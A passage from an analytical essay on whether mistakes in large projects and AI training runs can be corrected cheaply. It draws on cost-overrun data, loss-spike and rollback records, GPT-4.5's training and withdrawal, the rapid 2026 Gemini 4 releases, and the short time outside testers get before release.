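The division into modular and non-modular projects is also weak. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted measure of modularity exists, so they used their own judgement. The four project types they called modular had the smallest mean overruns in the ranking they had just presented, so it is unsurprising that the modular group did better. Pipelines account for 437 of the 612 projects in that group. They put roads, which did almost as well as pipelines, in the other group.

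Moving roads to the modular group makes little difference. It raises that group's mean from 1.12 to 1.14 and the other group's mean from 1.54 to 1.64. Leaving out IT projects matters more, because the other group's mean falls to 1.33. The modular projects still did better, but by a smaller margin.

Solar's excellent cost record is based on 41 projects, one of which (2.4 per cent) overran by more than half. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) reproduces an earlier version of the database, which also had 41 solar projects but none with so large an overrun. With one case in 41, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 13 per cent. That range is still far below nuclear power's 55 per cent, but it overlaps with the share for roads.

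Other data support the contrast between solar and nuclear. Hurley, writing for Boston University, describes a separate study there of 662 energy projects. Nuclear plants cost about twice their estimates on average, while solar farms and transmission lines did best. The evidence on size is less consistent. In the Boston data, the risk of overruns rose significantly for projects above 1,561 megawatts. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers, summarised in Grist magazine, found that only dams did worse as they got bigger. Nuclear plants overran whatever their size, and larger solar and wind projects overran less. Wilson and colleagues also found fewer overruns in larger solar and wind projects, but more in larger nuclear plants. Across these studies, building a big project from small units does not appear to be a problem.

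These cost figures don't directly measure how well anyone corrected a mistake. A cost overrun shows that the estimate was wrong, and sometimes the extra money paid for a correction, as when American utilities rebuilt parts of their reactors to meet new safety rules. A project can also come in on budget and still be a mistake. The cracks at Civaux 1 appeared far too late to count towards the plant's construction cost. The IT data leave out cancelled projects, because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. A company that recognised a project was hopeless and stopped it after a month would have corrected its mistake cheaply, but the project would not appear in the data.

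Cost overruns are an especially poor guide to mistakes in training runs. The developer largely decides in advance how much computation to use, so a run can cost just what the developer planned and still produce a faulty model. The IT projects in the record are also a weak comparison for training runs, since many of them were systems for managing supply chains, company resources or staff.

### When small units have no substitute

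Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies ranging from household appliances to nuclear plants to see whether the size of one unit, measured by its capacity or cost, correlated with other features. They reported the strength of each correlation as *R*², the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line fit to the other.

- Smaller units had higher learning rates, with an *R*² of 0.33.
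- Cheaper units had shorter working lives, with an *R*² of 0.80.
- Cheaper units had fewer component parts, with an *R*² of 0.77.

Unit size is therefore linked to learning rates, but it leaves two-thirds of the variation in them unexplained. Wilson and colleagues also checked whether the link came from the usual way of calculating learning rates, which counts total capacity and so mixes the effect of making more units with the effect of making each unit bigger. When they counted units instead, the *R*² was again 0.33.

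The links with lifetime and complexity are much stronger, and both matter for correction. A short life gives the owner an early chance to buy something better, and a simpler product has fewer parts that a change could disrupt. But the link with lifetime is partly to be expected, since few people would pay a billion dollars for something that wears out in a year. Frontier AI models don't fit the pattern, because each one costs as much as a power plant but lasts no longer than a household appliance.

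Wilson and colleagues caution that each of their comparisons involves only two variables, so it leaves out others, such as profitability, that may matter more. Some technologies also don't fit the pattern. Nuclear power, for example, became more expensive with experience but still spread because governments supported it. Larger units can also be the better way to cut costs. Growth in the size of coal plants accounts for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

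Their most important caveat is that some large things have no small substitute. Solar panels can replace a power station because customers cannot tell the difference between the electricity they produce. Nothing small does the job of a long-haul aircraft, a steelworks or a cement plant. Large numbers of small units also need coordination, and pollution from many scattered sources is harder to control than pollution from a few large ones. The point about pollution supports the argument that a few large AI projects are easier to oversee than many small ones.

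### Can a training run be divided?

The hardware for giant AI training runs can be built from repeated units. Flyvbjerg lists server farms alongside solar and wind farms as things that grow by repetition, and the 2026 paper identifies data centres as a modular type on which data would be useful. If one chip among 100,000 fails during a training run, technicians can replace it and the run can resume from the latest checkpoint.

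The model, by contrast, is built through repeated updates to one shared set of weights. At each step of training, the chips process different pieces of data and combine their results into a single update. The next step starts from the updated weights, so a fault that enters at one step can influence everything after it, and engineers cannot later remove just the part that a bad batch of data produced. Flyvbjerg and colleagues define a module as a unit whose parts are strongly connected to each other and only weakly connected to anything outside, which makes an ordinary model one very large module.

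IT shows most clearly why weak connections matter, because engineers build IT systems from many components and projects still go far over budget. In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed that trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no dependencies, while one was linked to 75 others. In each of 5,000 simulated projects, one random component went over budget and passed its overrun on through the links. The totals followed the same kind of heavy-tailed curve as the real data. The mechanism could therefore produce such a pattern, though the researchers had built in component overruns of up to 280 times and a few highly connected components. Dividing a system into parts does little to contain a fault if the parts still depend closely on each other.

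A thousand solar panels produce a thousand times as much electricity as one, but the abilities of small models don't add up in the same way. A thousand copies of a small model can answer a thousand times as many questions, yet if a question is too hard for one copy, adding more helps only up to a point. So the hardest tasks may need a large model.

Some researchers are trying to make models more modular. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model made of "experts", sections of the network that specialise in different material. The researchers first trained a shared model on public data and froze it. Each owner of private data could then train an expert separately alongside the shared model, and the researchers combined the experts without training them together. An owner who later changes their mind can have their expert removed without retraining the rest. If a fault came from one owner's data,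 removing that expert would correct it quickly and take little computing.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the idea to post-training. Developers usually train one skill after another, and later training in mathematics and coding can damage the safety behaviour the model learned earlier. Training a separate expert for each skill avoids this and reduces the training needed for upgrades. Adding five skills one at a time takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 rounds of training if the developer has to retrain on all the existing skills each time, but only five with separate experts. The separation is less complete than in FlexOlmo, though, because post-training the experts worked only when the researchers also let some of the shared layers change. The model also grows with each expert, so it takes more compute to run.

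Both methods start from a shared model that was already trained as a whole. A developer could replace a faulty coding expert much as a solar farm replaces a panel. But with the method in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, a fault from pretraining would still be present in every expert. Upgrading the shared model currently means retraining all the experts, so correcting the fault at its source would mean redoing the large run and then all the small ones.

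## GPT-4.5 and other very large training runs

Redoing a large pretraining run is the most expensive correction a developer can face, so developers try hard to avoid it. They test their plans on small models, forecast how well the large one should perform, and monitor it closely during training. Developers catch most of the faults that would otherwise ruin a run this way. These precautions did not prevent OpenAI's problem with GPT-4.5, which trained successfully but cost so much to use that, within seven weeks of its release, OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model from one of the company's two main services.

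### Small trials and a forecast

The leading AI companies publish little about their training runs. One of the fullest recent records is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi describes how it trained six models and releases the logs, data and code. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

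The team based many of its decisions on trials with much smaller models. Such trials take little compute, but their results are often ambiguous. For example, the team had planned to process 67 million tokens before each update of the weights, close to what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a similar model. In scaled-down tests on three small models, halving this number lowered the training error by 3 to 5 per cent in each. On text held back from training, two of the models improved by about 1 per cent or less and the third got very slightly worse, but the team halved the number anyway.

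Developers also use small runs to fit a scaling law. In its simplest form, the prediction error *L* depends on the amount of computation *C*:

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *a* × *C*^−*b*

Here *c* is the error that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used, and *a* and *b* describe how quickly the rest of the error shrinks.

Suppose three trial runs use 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations) and end with errors of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. The first tenfold increase cut the error by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 80 per cent as much. If each later cut is also 80 per cent of the one before, the next three tenfold increases will cut the error by 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP should end at about 1.93. With endless further increases, the error would approach 1.60, which is *c*. The three trials together use about a thousandth of the computation of the large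 run.

The developer can use the forecast to decide whether the large run is worth doing, and later to check whether it is on course. But the returns diminish. In this example, increasing the run to 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as much compute and lower the error by only another 0.07. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in the trials. If the last trial had ended at 2.25 instead of 2.24, the same method would have predicted 1.99 for the large run, changing the forecast by almost as much as the gain from that tenfold increase in compute. In the essay *AI's Scale*, the sociologist of technology MacKenzie (2026) points out that scaling "laws" are generalisations from past results and could break down.

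Predictions from smaller models have worked well in at least one case. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It measured the error on internal code that was not on the internet and so could not have slipped into the training data. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The company added that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

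### Hardware failures and loss spikes

Checkpoints limit how much work a fault can destroy during a run. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Its largest model trained for 450,000 steps, so returning to the latest checkpoint lost at most 0.06 per cent of the run. Every half hour, a program checked the recent training errors. If the error had stayed abnormally high for ten steps in a row and had also jumped far enough, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble.

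Broken hardware is the most common reason for a restart. Meta trained OPT-175B, released in 2022, on 992 chips for about two months and published a logbook of the run. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by Meta's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. When the model's error began to grow uncontrollably, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and made the updates to the model smaller.

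By 2024 Meta was using about 16,000 chips to train the largest Llama 3 model. It recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, because software handled the rest, and the chips spent more than 90 per cent of the period on useful training. The run had far more interruptions in total than the smaller OPT run but needed less attention from engineers, and its interruptions were roughly a quarter as frequent per chip per day.

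Numerical trouble usually appears as a loss spike, a sudden jump in the prediction error. Google saw about 20 of them while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model released in 2022. Its engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not come back. When they fed the same batches to the model from a different checkpoint, there was no spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a result of this kind as evidence that bad examples alone can't explain spikes. Spikes seem to occur only when a particular batch is used with the model in a particular state, so skipping data can work even if there is nothing wrong with the data.

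In the K2 run, restarting from the latest checkpoint did not always clear an error spike. Near step 199,500, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the spike returned at almost exactly the same step after each restart. The run got past that point only after engineers went back to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later it got stuck again, and it restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before engineers chose an earlier one. The team had deliberately put no limit on repeated restarts, so that a series of failures at one step would alert an engineer.

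One team trained all the K2 models with similar methods, so they also allow a rare comparison between sizes. In this table, a rollback means returning to a checkpoint earlier than the latest one.

| Parameters | Tokens (trillions) | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per trillion tokens | Longest rollback, as share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 5.0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0% |
| 3.7 billion | 21.9 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04% |
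| 7 billion | 21.9 | 43 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 32 billion | 21.9 | 13 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| 36 billion | 21.9 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 375 billion | 15.1 | 40 | 2.6 | 0.9% |

The largest model was the least stable, but the 7-billion-parameter model was nearly as unstable and the 32-billion-parameter model was much more stable than either. Size alone would have been a poor predictor of which runs would be unstable. The longest rollback in the largest run discarded less than 1 per cent of that run, a smaller share than the longest rollback in the 7-billion run.

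### Have large runs become steadier?

For a while, developers seemed to have solved the problem of spikes. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, without a single rollback. In July 2025, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported that it had trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Moonshot had modified the training method to keep certain internal numbers from growing too large.

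DeepSeek's next big model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was harder to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes "notable instability challenges". Rollbacks got the run going again, but the loss spikes returned. The company traced them to extreme values in the parts of the network that divide work among many "experts", and the mechanism for choosing experts seemed to make the extremes worse. DeepSeek capped the values and also began choosing the experts using slightly older weights, which broke the feedback between the choice and the latest update. This second remedy slowed training by about 20 per cent, so a program switched it on only after a spike, following a short rollback, and switched it off later. The company does not fully understand why either remedy works.

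Trials would not necessarily have revealed such problems. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes "time-bomb" spikes that emerge only after prolonged training, even in designs that suppress spikes that appear sooner. The timing of spikes can also vary between training recipes. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the vast majority of spikes in the K2 Team's previous model came in the first 40 per cent of training. In the new 32-billion-parameter model, the closest to it in design, only about half came that early. The team suspects this is because it no longer made the updates gradually smaller during pretraining.

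So large runs have not become steadily more stable, and a new design can bring back a problem that an earlier one had avoided. But the response to faults has improved. Engineers or their software now notice most hardware and numerical faults within an hour or so and repair them with little loss, even in very large runs. This counts against a simple version of the second premise, that the faults of giant runs show up late.

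### Faults that do not disturb the error curve

A falling error shows that the model is getting better at predicting its data, which is of little help if the data are wrong. MacKenzie gives an example from Lonneke van der Plas, who works on language models for Maltese. Much of the Maltese on the internet is bad machine translation, and she finds that using all of it produces a much worse model than carefully selecting the good part. A model that has learned bad Maltese will predict more of it rather well, so the error may fall as expected unless the developer tests the model on good Maltese held back from training.

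Developers therefore also give checkpoints ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics or programming. These tests can come late. The K2 Team first ran the main tests it used to track its largest model in the second phase of pretraining, after the model had processed seven trillion tokens. Individual results can also mislead. Scores on two of the tests dropped sharply at one later checkpoint and recovered by the next.

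Even so, a developer can change course in the middle of a long run. Between the two phases, the K2 Team kept the model's weights but changed the training data, using more web text and replacing some source code with worked reasoning about code. This would not remove a bad habit the model had already learned, but it is much cheaper than starting again.

Pretraining reveals even less about unwanted behaviour, much of which comes from post-training. The error curve also can't show whether customers will think the finished model is worth what it costs to run.

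### How OpenAI made GPT-4.5

In a spring 2025 video, OpenAI staff discussed how they made GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-generated summary of the conversation, and Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes parts of it and adds his own comments.

The project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a large new computing cluster would become available. OpenAI aimed to build a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4. By its convention, a hundredfold increase in scale raised the version number by one, so a tenfold increase raised it by half. Preparation took about a year and included several very large trial runs to test whether each improvement would still help at full size, since some techniques that work on small models help less as models grow.

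No single cluster of computers was big enough, so OpenAI spread the run across several and had to change how its software tracked the model's state. The project took hundreds of people and, by one team member's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort. The team started the run with known problems unsolved, because waiting to fix everything would have delayed it unreasonably. Hardware failures were frequent at first, as is usual with a new generation of chips. At one point the expected time to completion was about two years. That estimate fell as the team fixed problems, and some changes made during the run helped more than expected.

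The most persistent fault was a crash that happened once every hundred or every thousand steps, rarely enough that it would have been easy to ignore. The run also had several other bugs with apparently unrelated symptoms, and the team voted on the likely cause. The correct explanation, which got the fewest votes, was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software that OpenAI and most other developers use. The error was on a code path that few users reach. When one engineer corrected the line, all the symptoms disappeared.

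A vigilant team also has to deal with false alarms. When asked how often something in the run had looked very bad and then turned out to be fine, one team member said about half the time. If the team had stopped the run for every worrying sign, it would have wasted a lot of time on faults that did not exist.

### Release, price and withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview". In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) called it its largest model yet and reported no significant increase in safety risk. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, the company's mainstream model. According to *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025), it correctly answered 62.5 per cent of a set of difficult factual questions, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of question.

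The reception was mixed. The OpenAI team said in the video that people liked the model much more than expected. But Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model's capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors, two years after GPT-4.

It was also too large to run cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists a price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Lockwood compares this with a version of GPT-4o and finds that GPT-4.5's input price was 15 times as high. He reasons that if OpenAI's profit margins were the same for both, GPT-4.5 needed about 15 times as many chips to answer a request, or 120 instead of eight. But its output price was only ten times as high, so the same reasoning could equally give 80 chips.

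On 14 April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presented a cheaper model at $2 for input and $8 for output, and announced that GPT-4.5 would disappear from the API on 14 July. (The API, or application programming interface, is the service through which other companies build a model into their own products.) OpenAI's own results show how close the two models were, alongside o3-mini, a small model from a different line of research:

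| Test (per cent) | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.8 | 90.2 | 86.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7 | 48.1 | 87.3 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0 | 54.6 | 49.3 |
| Following difficult instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 54.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 |

GPT-4.5 was still slightly better at science and at following difficult instructions, but few customers would pay 37 times as much per input token for that. According to Techzine, an OpenAI spokesperson also said the company was withdrawing the model to prioritize developing future ones.

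Developers who relied on GPT-4.5 had three months to move to another model, and some were unhappy. In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum about the removal, one wrote that GPT-4.1 fell far short of GPT-4.5 in his own tests, while another admitted hesitating over the cost. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported similar dismay in June, when developers had less than a month left.

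After July 2025, GPT-4.5 was gone from OpenAI's API but still available in ChatGPT, so Lockwood is wrong to write that the public could no longer use it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, 16 months after its release, according to the company's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*. OpenAI dropped the model quickly from the API, where it was costly and had a close substitute, and kept it much longer for subscribers.

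### Reasoning models and Llama 4 Behemoth

While one part of OpenAI was building GPT-4.5, another was working on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, in September 2024, five months before GPT-4.5. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, the much smaller o3-mini was far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics, though much worse at recalling facts.

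Lockwood believes that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older supercomputer. His evidence is circumstantial. The reasoning model and GPT-4.5 came out so close together that OpenAI probably trained them on different machines, Microsoft had announced only one giant machine for GPT-4's successor, and OpenAI never made a video about how hard the reasoning model was to train. Even if he is right, larger pretraining runs and reinforcement learning were not full substitutes. Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, and OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for reasoning.

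Meta's experience was in some ways worse. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that it was still training on 32,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the model's release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, the New York Times reported that training had finished, that internal results had been poor, and that the leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning the model. Meta had still not released it at the end of 2025.

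Meta held Behemoth back, but it had already used the model's output to help train Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller open-weight model that it released in April. Any hidden fault that Behemoth passed on would now be in copies of Maverick that Meta could not recall, though no one has shown that Behemoth passed one on.

### Late discovery and quick withdrawal

Lockwood reads this history as showing that giant runs fail late and at great expense. GPT-4.5 fits that reading fairly well, since OpenAI spent two years and most of its effort on a model that it began to withdraw almost at once. He overstates the case when he adds that the original scaling laws failed here. Customers placed disappointingly little value on the model's lower error, but the scaling laws had never predicted how much they would value it. A member of the OpenAI team drew the same distinction, saying that the error falls predictably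 while the resulting intelligence shows in "intangible" ways.

The run's size was not the only reason OpenAI found out late. Before training the model, OpenAI could have estimated what it would cost to run from its number of parameters, but it could not have known how good the cheaper alternatives would be two years later. A long project leaves more time for circumstances to change, much as slow construction exposed American reactors to new safety rules. The training run was only part of the delay, since preparation had taken about a year.

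What happened after the release supports the opposing reading. OpenAI announced 46 days after releasing GPT-4.5 that it would remove the model from the API, and did so three months later. An electricity company with a disappointing reactor has no comparable option. In Collingridge's terms, the mistake took a long time to discover, but the remedy was fast and, for most customers, cheap. OpenAI couldn't recover the money it had spent on training, but it kept the methods it had developed for very large runs, and all PyTorch users could benefit from the bug fix.

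Several things made the withdrawal unusually easy. OpenAI had called the model a preview and warned at its release that it might not stay in the API. The high price discouraged people from depending on it. Above all, OpenAI had kept developing cheaper models, so it had replacements to offer. This is close to Croy's modest rule that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. Withdrawing a model would have been much harder for a developer that had put all its resources into one giant model, or for one whose model was cheap, popular and faulty in some less obvious way.

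### The commitment to data centres

The data centres are harder to give up than the models. In the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4.5 from its API, Microsoft unveiled Fairwater, a design that draws 450 megawatts, and Amazon unveiled Rainier, which has nearly half a million of Amazon's own chips. Meta is building an even larger site, Hyperion, in Louisiana. MacKenzie cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the world will spend $2.9 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2028.

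Microsoft bought its Wisconsin site more than a year and a half before anyone outside OpenAI could judge GPT-4.5. Like the American utilities, it committed before the first results came in. Lockwood blames the continued building on sunk cost, which is money already spent that no later decision can recover. But finishing a building can be right even if starting it was a mistake. Suppose a company has spent $7 billion on a site that needs another $3 billion, and the finished site will be worth $5 billion. The company should finish it, because it would then lose $5 billion overall, compared with $7 billion if it stopped now.

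An AI data centre would still be valuable without giant training runs because it has many other uses. Its owner can divide it among smaller training runs, use it for reinforcement learning, or run finished models for customers. Lockwood himself says that the giant machines are still useful for training, because spreading the work over more chips finishes a model sooner. An owner who gave up giant runs would mainly waste the extra money spent on joining so many chips into a single machine, which Lockwood considers harder and more expensive than building several smaller ones.

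Some of the surrounding investment will last much longer than any chip. MacKenzie describes a gas-fired power station under construction in Homer City, Pennsylvania, to help meet demand from data centres. It could supply 4.4 gigawatts, slightly more than all of Scotland uses at its winter peak. If AI turned out to need less electricity than expected, the owners would still want to sell the station's power.

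MacKenzie suggests that companies keep spending despite diminishing returns partly because they think the winner will take the whole market, so even a slightly better model could be worth a great deal. A company that believes this will fear having too few chips much more than having too many. The electricity planners Collingridge described also counted only shortage as an error, and kept building.

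## Gemini 4 and the pace of model releases in 2026

A data centre takes years to build, but new models now come out weeks apart. In the autumn of 2026 Google DeepMind released four versions of Gemini 4 in seven weeks, whereas OpenAI had spent two years on GPT-4.5. Frequent releases may help developers find and fix faults sooner, or they may leave too little time to look for faults at all.

### Four models in seven weeks

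Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the Gemini 4 models in a series of posts, from *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) on 30 September to *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* on 18 November. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third among all models on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

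| Model | Announced | Open to the public | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 50 |
| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 59 at launch, 60 in November |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | 54 |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 61 |

(Hydrogen's score comes from a Google chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog. Argon's follows from Artificial Analysis's finding in October that Carbon scored nine points higher.)

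The steps were very uneven. Nine points is a large gain, more than twice the gap between Neon and the best model in the world in November. Hydrogen was a cheaper, faster and weaker model. Neon beat Carbon by one point, and only at Neon's highest effort setting. Carbon's own score had moved by at least that much since its launch. At the default setting, Neon scored slightly below Carbon, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Customers mostly gained speed and lower prices. Artificial Analysis found that Neon took about 40 per cent less time per task and cost about 17 per cent less at standard prices.

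A newer model can also be worse in some respects. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Carbon made up facts more often than Argon on one test of factual knowledge.

It is unclear whether the four models share one pretrained base. Neon produces about 110 tokens a second compared with Carbon's 57, and Hydrogen costs half as much per token as Neon. These differences suggest that the models vary in size, in which case they can't all be one set of weights with different post-training. But speed also depends on the chips that run a model, and price also depends on what Google thinks customers will pay. Google could also have trained the smaller models on a larger one's output, so they might share its faults even if they don't share its weights.

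The timing is better evidence about the chances for correction. If pretraining took about three months, as is typical for a frontier model, it took longer than the whole series of releases. Google must then have prepared the models in parallel or derived some from others, and it had almost certainly begun pretraining for Neon before the public could use Argon. Complaints about Argon could still have influenced Neon's post-training, but they would have come too late to change its pretraining.

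Google had been releasing smaller models quickly for months. Fortune (2026) counted four of its Flash models, which are designed to be fast and cheap, in the 106 days to early September. By the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the gaps between the main ones were 63, 23 and 20 days. Google's chief executive had promised the flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, but it did not appear, and the list of model cards still had no entry for it in early November. The delay left Google without a leading model for a while, but customers kept getting new smaller ones. In July, Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* had predicted that such continuous releases would replace large, occasional ones.

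The premise that progress comes from a few very large training runs no longer describes what customers receive, though it may still describe the underlying pretraining.

### Where the computation goes

Developers use much of their computing power for work that never becomes a product. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of that went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models OpenAI released.

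This estimate weakens the claim that developers bet everything on one run, since a failed experiment is a cheap way to discover a mistake. But it covers only one company in one year, before reinforcement learning reached its present scale, and it does not show how large the biggest run was. A company could spend a tenth of its budget on one run and still find the result very hard to give up.

Post-training has been taking up a growing share of the computation used to make a model. In DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, post-training was about 0.2 per cent of the computation. A year later, the company reported that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 had used more than 10 per cent as much computation as pretraining. Post-training is still easier to redo than pretraining, but that advantage shrinks as post-training uses more computation.

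### How long runs last

Lockwood's evidence that many commercial runs now last only hours or days comes from an eight-minute conference talk, which he describes as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. He doesn't identify the developers or separate pretraining from later stages, so some of the short runs may have been post-training. He says developers prefer short runs partly because long ones need specialists on duty around the clock, and he knows few people who would do that twice.

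Epoch AI has a more general argument for why runs can't become very long. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer that starts a very long run today may lose to a rival that starts later with better equipment. Suppose both must finish at time *T*, and the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*. A run of length *L* starts at *T* − *L*, so the computation it gets per dollar is proportional to

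*L* × e^(*g*(*T* − *L*))

This is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. If chips are the only thing improving, at Epoch's estimate of *g* = 0.281 a year, the best length is about three and a half years. Better algorithms and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, and with all three the best length falls to 5.4 months.

For example, a developer with a deadline twelve months away gets 12 units of computation if it starts training at once and runs for the whole year. If it waits 6.6 months and runs for 5.4, it gets about 18 units, because everything has improved in the meantime. If it waits nine months, it gets about 16, because only three months are left for training.

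*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a study from a 2023 mentoring programme that Epoch itself took part in, tested the argument on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, slightly over the tightest limit but well within the others. The data fit the limits much better than the explanation behind them. If developers traded a longer run against better chips, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs of the same year, but the study found this pattern only in 2016, for which it had just four runs. The average run used chips two and a half years out of date and got about half the computation per dollar that it could have.

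This is partly because new chips arrive every year or two, so delaying a run by a month usually gains nothing. Companies also keep their chips after a run ends and don't have to justify the purchase with one model. The study concludes that Epoch's model misdescribes how developers choose, but that a limit of about six months remains plausible until 2030. Few of the 95 runs were at the frontier, where developers may behave differently. Lockwood recalls that the largest runs used newly made chips.

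If six months is roughly the limit, the twelve-month run in the earlier worked example was unrealistically long. Developers make a run bigger mainly by adding chips, and less by extending it. According to the study, short runs are harder to oversee because researchers have less time to examine the model as it develops, and inspectors who visit data centres periodically could miss a short run altogether.

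### Brockman's continuum

In April 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for frequent releases on safety grounds, in a statement that Willison (2023) quotes. He said that people will miss some of their errors in predicting what a technology will do unless it has "early and frequent contact with reality". He proposed releasing a series of slightly better models, such as successive checkpoints from one training run, and contrasted this with OpenAI's habit of infrequent major upgrades.

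The proposal resembles Collingridge's advice, and it could help with the hardest case in the worked example, a fault that appears only after a certain amount of training. If users receive every checkpoint, they encounter the fault soon after it emerges, in a model only slightly better than the last. With infrequent upgrades, they might first encounter it in a much more capable model. The drawback is that users become the testers, which is acceptable if the fault is a clumsy answer but not if the model helps someone with a biological weapon.

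Developers have followed half of the advice by releasing models often, but they give successive checkpoints mainly to testers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 as well as the versions it was considering for release. xAI (2026) gave outsiders an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 so they could test which requests it refused, and ran its own safety tests throughout training. This keeps much of the benefit without exposing the public to unfinished models, though a few testers will miss things that millions of users would find.

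Google also released two of its models, Argon and Carbon, in stages. Each went to selected cybersecurity defenders 13 days before the public. According to Franzen, Google planned to use the interval before Carbon's wider release to gather feedback and adjust its safeguards. It skipped this stage for Neon. That decision is defensible, because much of the evidence about an old model still applies to a new one that is similar. With safeguards switched off, Neon scored 48.3 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, against 54.8 per cent for Carbon, which was already on sale.

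Brockman's argument depends on developers learning from one release before making the next. The public had been using Carbon for only two days when Google released Hydrogen, and for eight days when it released Neon, so Google can have learned very little from ordinary users of Carbon in time to change either model. Releases this close together resemble the American reactor orders of the 1960s more than a series of experiments, except that Google can still change or withdraw the models afterwards.

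### Less time to test

Outside testers had little time even before the pace of releases increased. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before release. OpenAI reported between two and three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and other testers may have had much less time. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before its release.

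Google announced its four Gemini 4 models an average of 16 days apart. If testers needed five weeks for each, they would have been testing about two models at a time, and would still have been working on Carbon when Google released Hydrogen and Neon. They could hire more people, share results between similar models, or test only some of them. Testing in parallel gives each model five weeks, but it doesn't let the results for one influence the next.

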